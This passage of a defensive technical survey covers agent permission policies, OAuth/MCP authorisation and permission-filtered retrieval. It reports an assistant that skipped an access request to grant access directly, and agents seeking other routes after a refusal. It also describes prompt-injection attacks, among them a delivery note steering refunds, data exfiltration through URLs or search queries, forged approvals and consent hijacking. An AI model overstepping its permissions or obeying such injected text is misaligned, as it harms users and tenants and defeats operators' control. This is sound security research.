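Suresh and Gao fairly call the unprotected arguments and unlabelled fields gaps in the policy rather than failures of enforcement. But they froze the policies before the tests, so the gaps that attackers used against GPT-4o were presumably open for GPT-5.4 too. GPT-5.4 seems not to have proposed the calls that would have passed through them. Its zeros therefore reflect the model's behaviour as well as AgentCap's checks, and another model could do worse with the same policy.

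A check on a call's tool name and arguments can also miss some of the call's effects. A tool named "create report", for example, may contact an outside website or start another program. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that add a check below the level of the tool call. One, ceLLMate, intercepts the web requests that an agent's browser sends. Another, AgentBound, confines the server process that runs the tool so it can't reach files or networks outside its permissions, regardless of the call's contents.

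## Choosing the smallest workable set of permissions

A gate enforces its policy even if the policy has gaps, as AgentCap's does. Least privilege is hard to write into a policy because Dana's request doesn't fully determine which permissions the task needs. For example, the assistant may find that the buyer of order 1182 paid in two instalments and then have to look up which payment to refund.

Most programs hold far more permissions than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Models don't correct for this on their own. The paper also cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

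### Four limits and no single minimum

A permission can be too broad in at least four ways:

| Limit | For Dana's refund | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Read orders and issue refunds | The assistant changes North's payout account |
| Argument | Order 1182, at most 40 euros | It refunds order 2044 |
| Time | Until the refund has gone through | An injection an hour later uses the leftover permission |
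| Combination | No outside websites in a session that reads orders | It reads an order and sends the details out in a web address |

*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping privilege low throughout a task, and a system can do one without the other. The paper measures the authority that agents keep after they last use it.

Even a fixed task may have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) checked this against the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Let A(F) be the set of all operations that a set of permissions F allows. F is sufficient for a task T if T ⊆ A(F), and F is smaller than G if A(F) is a proper subset of A(G). Two sufficient sets of permissions can each allow an operation that the other doesn't, so neither is smaller.

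For example, an agent can read project information in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two permissions. One allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, while the other allows 565, 61 of which do. The better choice depends on whether the company worries more about leaks or about damage. Xu found no unique minimum for about 30% of the tasks built from Microsoft's table and 3.2% of those built from Google's. These tasks came from the structure of the tables, so the rates don't measure how often the problem arises for working agents.

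Microsoft also gives each permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but the candidates for a task often share the same level. For example, two permissions that suffice for the same task are both at level 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

### Policies written by hand

A person who knows the tools well can write a very good policy by hand. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) wrote rules this way for Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated tasks and attacks, and reduced attack success from 70.3% to zero. But someone has to write such rules for every kind of task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that this work is error-prone and that Progent's guarantees depend on it. The alternatives below automate some or all of the writing.

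### Progent's policies from the user's request

Progent's main method has a model write the policy, while ordinary code enforces it and controls changes to it:

1. A model reads Dana's request and the list of tools, but no retrieved data, and writes the first policy. It might allow a refund only if the order is 1182 and the amount is at most 40.
2. Code checks each proposed call and refuses any that no rule allows.
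3. After each call, a model decides whether the result might require a change of policy. It doesn't see the result at this point.
4. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
5. A solver, which is a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, looks for any call that the new policy allows and the old one refuses.

If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Any other change needs approval. If the delivery note persuades the model to add order 2044 at step 4, the solver will detect the expansion. It would also detect a legitimate expansion, such as permission to look up the second instalment, and it can't distinguish between the two.

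With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on Agent Security Bench from 70.3% to 3.9%. The first policy, without updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. For the main results, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy expansion to simulate a careless user. Three adaptive attacks, including text that told the model to widen its policy, raised the success rate only slightly. This suggests that most of the protection came from the model writing sensible policies, and little of it from the solver's guarantee.

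Shi and colleagues report that Progent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, but in Suresh and Gao's comparison with AgentCap, Progent's completion rate was about 13 percentage points lower. The AgentDojo tests kept non-sensitive, read-only tools open throughout, so they mainly measured control over actions.

### MiniScope's use of existing permissions

Many online services already group their operations into OAuth scopes, the permissions a user sees when connecting an app to an account. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes these groups from the service's documentation instead of having a model write the policy. It treats one scope as broader than another if the first contains all of the second's operations.

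The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and a solver then chooses the scopes. Let x_v be 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(v) be the number of operations that v allows. The solver minimises

Σ cost(v) · x_v

on the condition that at least one selected scope allows each planned call. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse answer. Suppose one call works with scope X, which allows 5 operations, or with scope Z, which allows 6, and a second call works only with Z. The call-by-call method selects both scopes, although Z alone is enough.

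MiniScope then asks the user to refuse the new scopes or allow them once, for the session, or always. Ordinary code checks every later call against what the user granted.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models matched the solver's answer 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. The solver also identified six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the interface described the connector as read-only.

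These tests measured how small the permissions were, not how many attacks they stopped. MiniScope would give Dana's assistant whatever refund scope the payment service offers, which probably covers every refund at North, and the refund of order 2044 would go through. Zhu and colleagues chose coarse permissions because finer ones would mean asking the user more often.

### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

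Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, control which tools the model can call at each step. Every tool has a contract that states what information it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and which approvals it requires. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, searches for the chain of tools from the current state to the goal with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

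Low-risk tools count as 0, medium-risk tools as 1 and high-risk tools as 4. The operator sets λ according to how much extra work the agent should do to avoid risk. The model then gets only the next tool in the chain, and a medium- or high-risk tool stays unavailable until a trusted source records the required approval. For Dana, the assistant could look up the order, ask her to confirm, and only then call the refund tool.

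The test used 80 tasks with tempting but unauthorised tools, three injections per task, and a simulated agent that obeyed every injection if it had the tool to do so. Attacks always succeeded when the agent had all the tools. They succeeded 75% of the time when it had every tool whose inputs were ready, 25% when it had only the causally needed ones, and never when the risk rules were added. The last two rates were exactly the same with seven commercial and open models.

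This uniformity reflects the benchmark's design more than the models' behavior. Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks, the risk labels and the attacks themselves, and the 25% is the 20 of 80 tasks that contained a dangerous shortcut. Some of the approvals are also weak, since reading a file is enough to record its deletion as approved. When the researchers let injected text forge an approval, attack success returned to 25%. Once Dana has confirmed and the refund tool is available, the method doesn't check the order number, so it needs a gate like AgentCap's behind it.

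A safety rule can easily block real work if λ is set too low. With λ at 0.5, the search chose short routes through dangerous tools and stopped because they lacked approval, so half of the tasks that needed an authorised action failed. With λ at 2, it chose the longer route through the approval step and completed all of these tasks.

### Harmless permissions that combine badly

Reading an order and opening a web page are both routine, but an assistant that can do both can put a buyer's address into the URL of a page that an attacker controls, and the attacker's server will record it. Risk labels on individual tools don't account for this combination, as Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named limits on combined permissions as one of the two main unresolved gaps.

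One remedy is a list of forbidden combinations of permissions. AgentCap has one, and Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes adding such a list to a permission ceiling for each role and a classifier that judges what the task needs. The list is hard to complete because even fifty permissions form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and the permissions in a dangerous combination may belong to different agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore proposes examining how permissions combine across a company's agents at the design stage.

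Banning a pair of permissions outright also blocks useful work. For example, the assistant must read order 1182 and send an email to tell the buyer about the refund. It is better to restrict the email tool's recipient argument, so that in this session the tool can write only to the buyer's address on record. A short list of permitted sites restricts web access in the same way. An outright ban makes sense when any such restriction would make the tool useless.

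### Blocked work and reflexive approval

The main objection to all these methods is that a policy strict enough to stop attacks will also block legitimate steps that nobody foresaw. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve such steps, but people who get many of these requests learn to click yes.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. No attacks succeeded against Progent when a person reviewed every expansion of permissions, but Shi and colleagues assumed a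 reviewer with strong security awareness, which few of these testers showed.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that letting users set rules in advance didn't improve protection. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who approved each action individually blocked about 60% of the excess actions. People who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked a share 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. They also saw fewer prompts than the other group, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation, and some of the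 actions probably looked helpful.

One response is to ask users for approval less often. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates expanded permissions and needed approval. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required confirmation for 18–60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% drop in Claude Code's approval prompts when commands run without approval inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks they can reach.

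Another option is to ask users to approve something larger than a single command, such as a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. They clearly read the plans more carefully, although many rejections are probably about the quality of the work rather than its safety.

Anthropic's solution is to have a model review each action. In the experiment, the model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It is a good replacement for an inattentive person, but not for a policy gate. In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, it still missed 7% of deliberately designed attacks after improvements.

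For the support assistant, Dana's attention is best used on a single confirmation showing the order number and amount, which ordinary code copies from the actual tool call. Fixed rules can handle the rest. In Yan's study, "never" rules blocked all 31 excess actions they covered, without depending on anyone's attention at the time.

### Agents that use a screen, browser or shell

Permissions are easier to narrow when a tool has a name and separate arguments. A rule for a refund tool can limit both the order and the amount, because each has its own field. If the assistant instead operates the payment service's website through a browser, its actions are clicks and keystrokes. A click at the same position may issue a refund on one page and close a window on another, so Christodorescu and colleagues consider it pointless to write rules at that level. Progent can't handle such agents. Shi and colleagues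 suggest confining clicks to a region of the screen, but a change in the page's layout would break such a rule.

Checking the browser's web requests, as ceLLMate does, recovers some of the meaning. But this approach relies on website developers to explain what each request does, and nobody yet has a reliable way to predict from Dana's sentence which requests the task will need.

A shell, which runs typed commands, has a different problem because one command can start any program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports about coding agents, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but whoever approves it approves all the code in that file. Anthropic found that 5% of Claude Code's command-line users had allowed every shell command and another 43% had allowed something nearly equivalent, such as any Python program. Refusing one command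 may not help much either, because agents tend to look for another route after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) observes, and a shell usually offers several.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which sets a ceiling on a coding agent's permissions before the agent reads any project files, so text in those files can't influence the ceiling. Its file tools take a path that a rule can check, but its shell tool takes a single string and has only the general label "Exec". A sandbox can limit what the command reaches, whatever the string contains. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If the payment service offers a refund tool with separate fields, giving the assistant that tool is much easier than making a browser or a shell equally safe.

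## Who runs the tools: the application, the client or the model provider

Even a refund tool with separate fields for the order and the amount is safe only if code checks those fields before the money moves. The party that executes the call can always run this check, but other parties can do so only if the executing party shows them the fields in time. If the support firm's own server contacts the payment service, the firm can put a policy gate just before that step. If the model provider contacts the payment service, the firm may first see the amount in the finished response, after the refund has gone through.

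A tool is model-owned when it runs with standing credentials on the model's decision alone, and the application has no chance to check the call. The same refund tool can therefore be model-owned in one product and not in another. Even when a tool is model-owned, the model only proposes the call. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry it out.

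### Three places to run the tool loop

If Dana used a desktop assistant, the loop could run on Dana's own computer. The assistant, as the client, would receive the model's proposed call and run it with a credential stored there. It could check every argument, and refuse a call or ask Dana first. But the support firm couldn't rely on these checks, because Dana, or malware on the computer, could alter the program and its logs. The payment service would have to repeat any check that protects North from its own staff.

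In the support assistant, the loop runs on the application's server, so the firm sees each call before it happens, holds the credential and keeps the log. ScopeGate and AgentCap both need a checkpoint of this kind. Most of Anthropic's tool traffic goes to tools that developers define and run themselves. Anthropic calls these tools "client-executed", whether they run on a firm's server or in a program on a laptop.

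The model provider can also run the loop, as Anthropic does for web search, web fetching, code execution and a tool that searches for other tools. One request from the application may trigger several searches, because the model reads each result and decides whether to search again before the application receives a response. The response includes a record of the calls and their results, which the application can log, but it can't block calls that have already run. It has to control access earlier, when it chooses which tools to enable.

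However, the loop pauses when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. It also returns control before a hosted tool runs if the model requested one of the developer's tools at the same time. An application could stop at that point, but it can't rely on the model to request both together.

A hosted search only reads, but its query can carry the buyer's address out of the system, just as a web address can.

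Remote connectors carry more risk because they can act in other systems with a user's permission. In OpenAI's version, the application supplies an access token and the address of a remote tool server, and OpenAI's service calls the server. By default, the service first sends the application an approval request with the tool's name and arguments, and each approval covers one call. The application's code can answer the request without involving a person. It could approve the call only if the order number and amount match what Dana confirmed, which would put a policy gate inside the provider's loop.

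A developer can also set approvals to "never", which makes the connector model-owned. OpenAI's example for reading a user's Google Calendar does this. OpenAI doesn't store the access token, so the application must send it with every request. This limits how long the token is exposed, but not what OpenAI's service can do with it during that time. For example, the five tools in the built-in Gmail connector that search or read mail all need the `gmail.modify` scope, which also allows changes. OpenAI is phasing out these built-in connectors and doesn't support them for models released after 1 September 2026, but remote tool servers work the same way.

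| | Dana's computer | Application's server | Provider, hosted search | Provider, remote connector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees arguments before the call | Client | Application | Provider | Provider, and the application if approvals are on |
| Holds the credential | Client | Application | Provider, if the tool needs one | Provider, during each request |
| Can refuse one call | Client or Dana | Application | Provider | Remote server, and the application if approvals are on |
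| Can log the call | Client, in a log Dana could alter | Application | Provider; the application gets a record afterwards | Provider and remote server; the application gets a record |

### Whose identity the call should carry

Each request to the payment service also needs to identify the user who made it. Many assistants use a service account that identifies only the assistant. The payment service's log then shows "support assistant" for every refund, and nobody can tell from it that Dana requested this one.

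The assistant could instead present Dana's login token. That limits it to Dana's rights, but the payment service can no longer tell the assistant from Dana, so it can't apply stricter rules to the assistant. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a test that shows why the distinction is useful. His team was testing an assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly, with no attacker involved. An application that recognises the caller as an assistant can refuse such a call even when the user is a real, signed-in employee.

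A call on someone's behalf should therefore carry both identities, and the service should allow it only if both parties have the right. That rules out the simple confused deputy but not the delivery note's attack, because Dana and the assistant may both refund order 2044. The check needs a third term:

allowed = (what Dana may do) ∩ (what the assistant may do) ∩ (what Dana granted for this task)

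Some jobs, such as a nightly count of open orders, have no user. For these jobs, the assistant should act under its own identity, with rights for that job alone. The first authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (2025) distinguished a token for a person from a token for an application acting as itself.

### Dana's refund with OAuth

OAuth is the standard that lets an app act on a user's account without the user's password. An authorisation server issues the tokens, and the service that holds the data or moves the money accepts them. Two extensions supply what the refund needs. Token Exchange puts both identities into one token, and Rich Authorization Requests describe a single action in detail. The refund could go like this:

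1. Dana signs in, and the application receives a token that identifies Dana.
2. Dana asks for the refund. Ordinary code shows the order number and amount, and Dana confirms them.
3. The application sends the authorisation server Dana's token, the assistant's own credential and the confirmed details, and requests a token for the payment service.
4. The authorisation server checks that Dana may make this refund and that the assistant may act for Dana. It then issues a short-lived token.
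5. The assistant's host attaches the token to the call, and the payment service compares the call with it.

In simplified form, the token contains:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" },
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "exp": "11:52:30",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "refund",
    "tenant": "north",
    "order": "1182",
    "max_amount": "40.00 EUR"
  }]
}
```

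The `sub` field identifies the person whose authority the call uses, and `act` identifies the party using it. Token Exchange also permits a token without `act`. This is impersonation, and it again makes the assistant indistinguishable from Dana. The `aud` (audience) field restricts the token to one service.

If the delivery note leads the model to propose a refund on order 2044, or 400 euros on order 1182, the payment service can refuse by itself. It couldn't do this with an AgentCap token, which has no field for the order or amount. An ordinary OAuth scope wouldn't let it do this either. Surapani and colleagues give the example of `email.send`, which doesn't specify the recipient or the task.

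The token above doesn't prevent two 40-euro refunds during its 30-second lifetime, so the payment service also needs an idempotency check like ScopeGate's. Biometric Update describes one that returns the original tracking number when a request is retried unchanged.

Step 2 is the weak point. If the model fills in the details from its context, the delivery note can influence the token as easily as the call, and the two will match when the payment service compares them. The details have to come from something Dana saw and confirmed, and the assistant must not be able to press the confirm button. Vuppala suggests a passkey or a biometric check for riskier requests, since the agent can't produce either. North has to decide what Dana may delegate, because neither OAuth extension determines that, and the payment service has to define what a "refund" entry means and enforce it. Surapani and colleagues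 see the unsolved problem as turning a request in ordinary language into an object that a service can enforce. A single refund is easy to specify, but "Sort out this week's complaints" has no obvious list of orders and amounts to put in a token.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has its own authorisation rules based on OAuth. Suppose the payment service offers its refund tool through an MCP server. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a similar request from the start:

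1. The assistant calls the server without a token. The server returns an error and a pointer to a document listing the authorisation servers it accepts.
2. The assistant sends Dana's browser to one of these, with a `resource` field that identifies the MCP server it wants to use.
3. Dana signs in there and consents. The assistant receives a token for that MCP server.
4. The assistant attaches the token to every request, and the server validates it every time.
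5. If the token lacks a scope, the server's error message specifies which one, and the assistant can request a wider token.

The current text of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires each server to reject tokens issued for any other server. Otherwise, a malicious tool server that received Dana's token could use it at another service that accepts tokens from the same issuer. This protection works only if the authorisation server supports binding a token to one destination, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges. The client must send the `resource` field whether or not the authorisation server supports this.

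An MCP server also must not pass the client's token onward. If the refund server needs to call a bank, it obtains a separate token from the bank's authorisation server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that if the refund server forwards the client's token instead, the bank's log may attribute the request to the wrong caller, a thief with a stolen token can use the refund server as a relay, and clients may get around the refund server's limits. Stack Overflow (2026) describes one alternative, in which the authorisation server issues a new token that records the resource, the client and the MCP server, so the last service in the chain can check all three.

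The confused deputy problem also arises in the consent process. Some MCP servers are proxies that use one fixed client identity with an outside service, whoever is using them. Once Dana has approved the proxy, the outside service may store a cookie and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can register a malicious client with the proxy and send Dana a link. When Dana clicks it, the outside service skips the consent screen because of the cookie, and the resulting authorization code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for access as Dana. The protocol therefore requires such proxies to get consent for each client separately before they contact the outside service.

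MCP had none of these rules at launch. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, lists the stages:

| Revision | Change to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None specified; each developer decided |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must specify which server a token is for |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves through a published document, without registering first |
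| July 2026 | Clients must check who issued an authorisation response; the older automatic registration is on its way out |

The July 2026 check addresses the mix-up attack. A client may deal with many authorisation servers, and an attacker who controls one can try to trick the client into sending it a code issued by an honest server. The client now records which issuer it expects and compares that with the issuer in the response. A gap remains because Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) only recommends that authorisation servers include this value. If a server leaves it out and hasn't advertised support for it, the client proceeds. The same revision forbids clients from using one authorisation server's credentials with another.

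Dissanayaka calls this revision a decisive hardening, but Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that it introduces no fundamentally new authorisation concepts, since other OAuth systems have used them all for years. Tabata's description seems more accurate for a support assistant, because the new rules make it harder to steal or misdirect a token but barely affect what the assistant can do with a token it holds legitimately.

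### What the protocol leaves to the application

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server can follow the protocol without checking authorisation at all. The OAuth rules also don't apply to tool servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output. These servers take their credentials from the local environment.

When a server does use the rules, its tokens usually carry scopes, and a scope may cover every refund at North. Dana consents when the authorisation server issues the token, but the assistant may use it hundreds of calls later for things Dana did not foresee. Dissanayaka leaves it to the agent's software to check that a call still matches what the user wants.

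Widening a token can also accumulate permissions. A client that needs another scope should request it along with all its earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. If the assistant starts with permission to read orders and then adds refunds, its new token covers both. This saves Dana from repeated consent screens, but it conflicts with least privilege, which limits how long permissions last and which ones are combined. A separate token for the refund would avoid this conflict.

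The protocol gives developers some places to add their own checks, but they have to choose to use them. Since July 2026, each web request to an MCP server has to repeat the tool's name in a header, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) team expects gateways to use it for authorisation. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate, the server must reject a request whose header and body disagree, so an attacker can't label a refund request with a harmless tool's name. The name doesn't include the order or the amount, so a gateway that checks those has to read the body or rely on tool developers to copy those arguments into headers. A server can also interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation, and it may require different scopes depending on the arguments.

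The same revision removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that needs to remember a half-finished refund now issues a handle, such as a draft number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. If the server accepted any valid handle, someone who guessed or saw Dana's handle could continue Dana's refund. MCP therefore forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and it recommends storing each handle under the user identity from the verified token. A handle should not serve as a capability, because it sits in text that the model can repeat to anyone.

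### Speed, local files and mixed designs

Developers have good reasons to accept less control. Every tool call that the application runs adds at least one round trip to the model, and for a small task, the round trip can take longer than the task itself. With hosted search, a developer doesn't have to build a search engine, a sandbox or the tool-calling loop. Programs on the user's computer can open files and applications that no outside server can reach. OpenAI offers a tunnel that connects its models to servers behind a company firewall without exposing those servers to the internet, but the company still has to decide which calls to allow.

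The usual compromise is to divide the tools by what they can do. OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* suggests that developers may want to keep a tool out of the provider's loop if it writes data or has financial or security implications. The support firm could let the provider search public delivery rules but keep refunds on the firm's own server. Surapani and colleagues propose a similar division by risk, with narrow tokens for low-risk reads and fresh approval from the user for payments.

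Dividing the tools doesn't protect data if they share a context. OpenAI warns that a malicious remote server can extract sensitive data from anything in the model's context, and a hosted search can carry order data out in its query. The firm could send the public question in a separate model request that contains no order data, then bring back only the answer. The answer is still untrusted text, so the firm shouldn't take an order number or an amount from it.

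Another design keeps the provider's loop but routes its tool calls through the firm's own gateway. The provider still controls when tools are called, but the firm's code receives the arguments before any tool runs. Dhamsania recommends a gateway for any company with more than a handful of MCP servers, because otherwise the checks depend on each server's developer. Surapani and colleagues note that checks close to the resource are harder to bypass than checks close to the model, but have less information about the task and often have only the credential holder's identity to work with. The support firm can give its gateway the missing information by recording Dana's confirmed order and amount before the model starts. The gateway then compares each proposed refund with that record.

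This also works for a desktop assistant, which can read files on Dana's computer but has to send refunds through the gateway. In both cases the payment service must accept refunds only from the gateway. If the assistant has its own payment key, perhaps left over from an early prototype, a hijacked model can use that key to skip the check.

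## Retrieving only what the user may read

A gateway that blocks bad refunds doesn't control what the assistant reads. Before the model proposes Dana's refund, retrieval has already searched an index that holds both North's and South's documents and put the best matches into the context. If one of those matches belongs to South, the model can repeat it to Dana without calling any tool.

### Relevance and permission

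Most assistants find documents by vector search. Software cuts each document into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When Dana asks how long customers have to return damaged goods, the same model turns the question into a vector, and the search returns the passages, often five, with the closest vectors.

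Comparing the question with every passage takes too long in a large collection, so vector databases usually return approximate matches. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) describes the widely used HNSW index, a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours. A search starts in a sparse top layer and moves towards vectors closer to the question, dropping down layer by layer. On the bottom layer it keeps a shortlist of perhaps 100 candidates and returns the closest few.

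None of these steps depends on who is asking. North's and South's return policies probably use much the same words, and South's may be the closer match to Dana's question. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorisation gap. They define the result that a secure search should return as

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here D is the whole collection, q is the question, θ is the lowest acceptable relevance, and P is the policy that permits or denies user u access to document d. The application has to take u from the login. If the search tool has a "tenant" field that the model fills in, text in a delivery note could cause the model to enter "South" there.

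### Where to apply the filter

An application can apply the permission at several points:

| Method | What the search covers for Dana | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | An index of North's documents only | Shared documents take up space in several indexes |
| Filter before the search | A list of the passages Dana may read | Slow if the list is long |
| Filter during the search | The shared index, skipping forbidden passages | The search may miss permitted passages |
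| Filter after the search | The shared index, with forbidden passages removed from the results | Too few passages may remain |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates separate collections as the strongest isolation and filtering results after the search as the weakest. By then the database has already returned the forbidden passage, so a single faulty filter lets it reach the model. The claims office in the book's running example filters by label during the search, filters the results again afterwards, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate collection.

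*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 studies of protections for retrieval systems and also favours early checks. In one of the studies, fetching first and filtering afterwards exposed forbidden passages in 86.1% of the basic queries, though the filter may still have removed them before any user saw them. But *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) summarises that study's argument as a rule that the permission check must come before any learned component. Under this rule, a model that re-sorts the search results, for example, should not see South's passages either.

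The survey also reports evidence for keeping the filter simple. One system that used AI to judge which passages suited a user's role scored 0.89 on F1, which combines missed and mistaken decisions, while a plain fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. But fixed filters depend on correct labels. Another defence remained vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5% to 10% of the documents' labels. If someone files a South document under North, every method in the table will show it to Dana.

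### When too few passages remain

Late filtering has a second problem, which is that it can discard most of the results. The usual remedy is to fetch more passages than the model needs. If the model needs k passages and the search fetches α times as many, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, show that the result falls short exactly when the forbidden share of the fetched passages exceeds

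1 − 1/α

Suppose the assistant needs five passages and fetches 25, so that α is 5 and the limit is 80%. Dana gets all five if 20 of the 25 belong to South, but only four if 21 do. If South has nine times as much material on the topic as North, about 22 or 23 of the 25 will be South's on average. Dana then gets two or three passages, even if North's archive has dozens of good ones.

How often filtering leaves too few passages depends partly on how the forbidden passages are distributed across the collection. Xu and colleagues hid 30% of a collection and fetched twice as many passages as needed, so a search fell short only when more than half of the fetched passages were hidden. This happened in 0.7% of searches when the hidden passages were chosen at random, 8% when they clustered by topic, and 26% when they were chosen to be close to the test questions. Fetching four times as many passages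 removed the shortfall in all three cases. Their system hid passages that were awaiting a security check, but the same arithmetic applies to permissions. Tenants' documents also cluster by topic, because each company writes mostly about its own products.

Filtering during the search avoids the shortfall in principle, since the search continues until it has enough permitted passages. Xu and colleagues got complete results this way with an index that compares the query with every vector. Filtering is harder with a graph index, because skipping forbidden vectors can cut the path to permitted ones. Han and colleagues tested two versions of ACORN, which filters while it moves through an HNSW graph. One version found less than 40% of the ten passages it should have returned. The other, which stores extra links to keep the graph connected, found 94% to 97%.

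### Veda's access-aware indexes

Separate indexes solve this problem but can use a lot of storage. In the three datasets that Han and colleagues used, one index for each role would have taken 5.3 to 15.1 times the space of a single index, because many roles could read the same documents. Their system, Veda, looks for a compromise within a storage budget:

1. It sorts the vectors into blocks according to exactly which roles may read them. The support assistant would have a block for North only, one for South only and one for both, which might hold the delivery company's rules.
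2. It copies blocks into other blocks where every reader may see the added material. Copying the shared block into North's gives Dana one index that needs no filter.
3. Once the budget runs out, it merges blocks if this lowers the estimated cost of searching. A merged group can contain vectors that some of its users may not read.
4. It builds an HNSW index for each group of more than roughly 3,000 vectors. Smaller groups are faster to scan from end to end.

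Mixed groups need a filter and a longer shortlist. If Dana may read 2,000 of a group's 10,000 vectors, Veda multiplies the shortlist length by 10,000/2,000, so 100 candidates become 500. Search time grows roughly in proportion. To avoid this work, Veda searches the fully permitted groups first. If the assistant needs five passages, Veda records the distance of the fifth-best one found. It then searches each mixed group with the original shortlist length, and increases it only if the group might contain a closer passage.

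With 10% extra storage, Veda was on average 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee, two earlier systems that also divide the index. A simplified version, EffVeda, searched nearly as fast and took 2 to 4 seconds to arrange a million vectors, compared with 77 to 1,339 seconds for Veda.

The access rules in these tests came from a benchmark with 64 to 87 roles, not from a working company. Han and colleagues also found that dividing the index helps little when a user may read most of the collection, so they send such searches to one ordinary index with a filter. A firm with two tenants doesn't need Veda, because it can build two indexes and store the shared documents twice. The method would be useful if North had dozens of departments with overlapping access, though Han and colleagues say that updating the groups after a permission is withdrawn is still an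 open problem.

### The OGX study

Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, measured the effect of permission checks in OGX, an open-source server for LLM applications formerly called Llama Stack. They invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. They compared four configurations, varying whether the client or the server ran the tool loop and whether the search checked permissions.

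Each configuration received 300 legitimate queries and 300 probes in which a user asked for another tenant's documents. It also received 90 probes with injected instructions, some of which impersonated a privileged role or tried to exploit a debugging mode.

| Tool loop | Permission check | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
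| Client | No | 98–100% | 80% | 3.6 s |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0% | 3.4 s |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 62% | 7.5 s |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0% | 6.4 s |

OGX checks whether the user may search a document store, and after the search it checks the label on each passage. The injections made no difference because these checks don't depend on the wording of the question.

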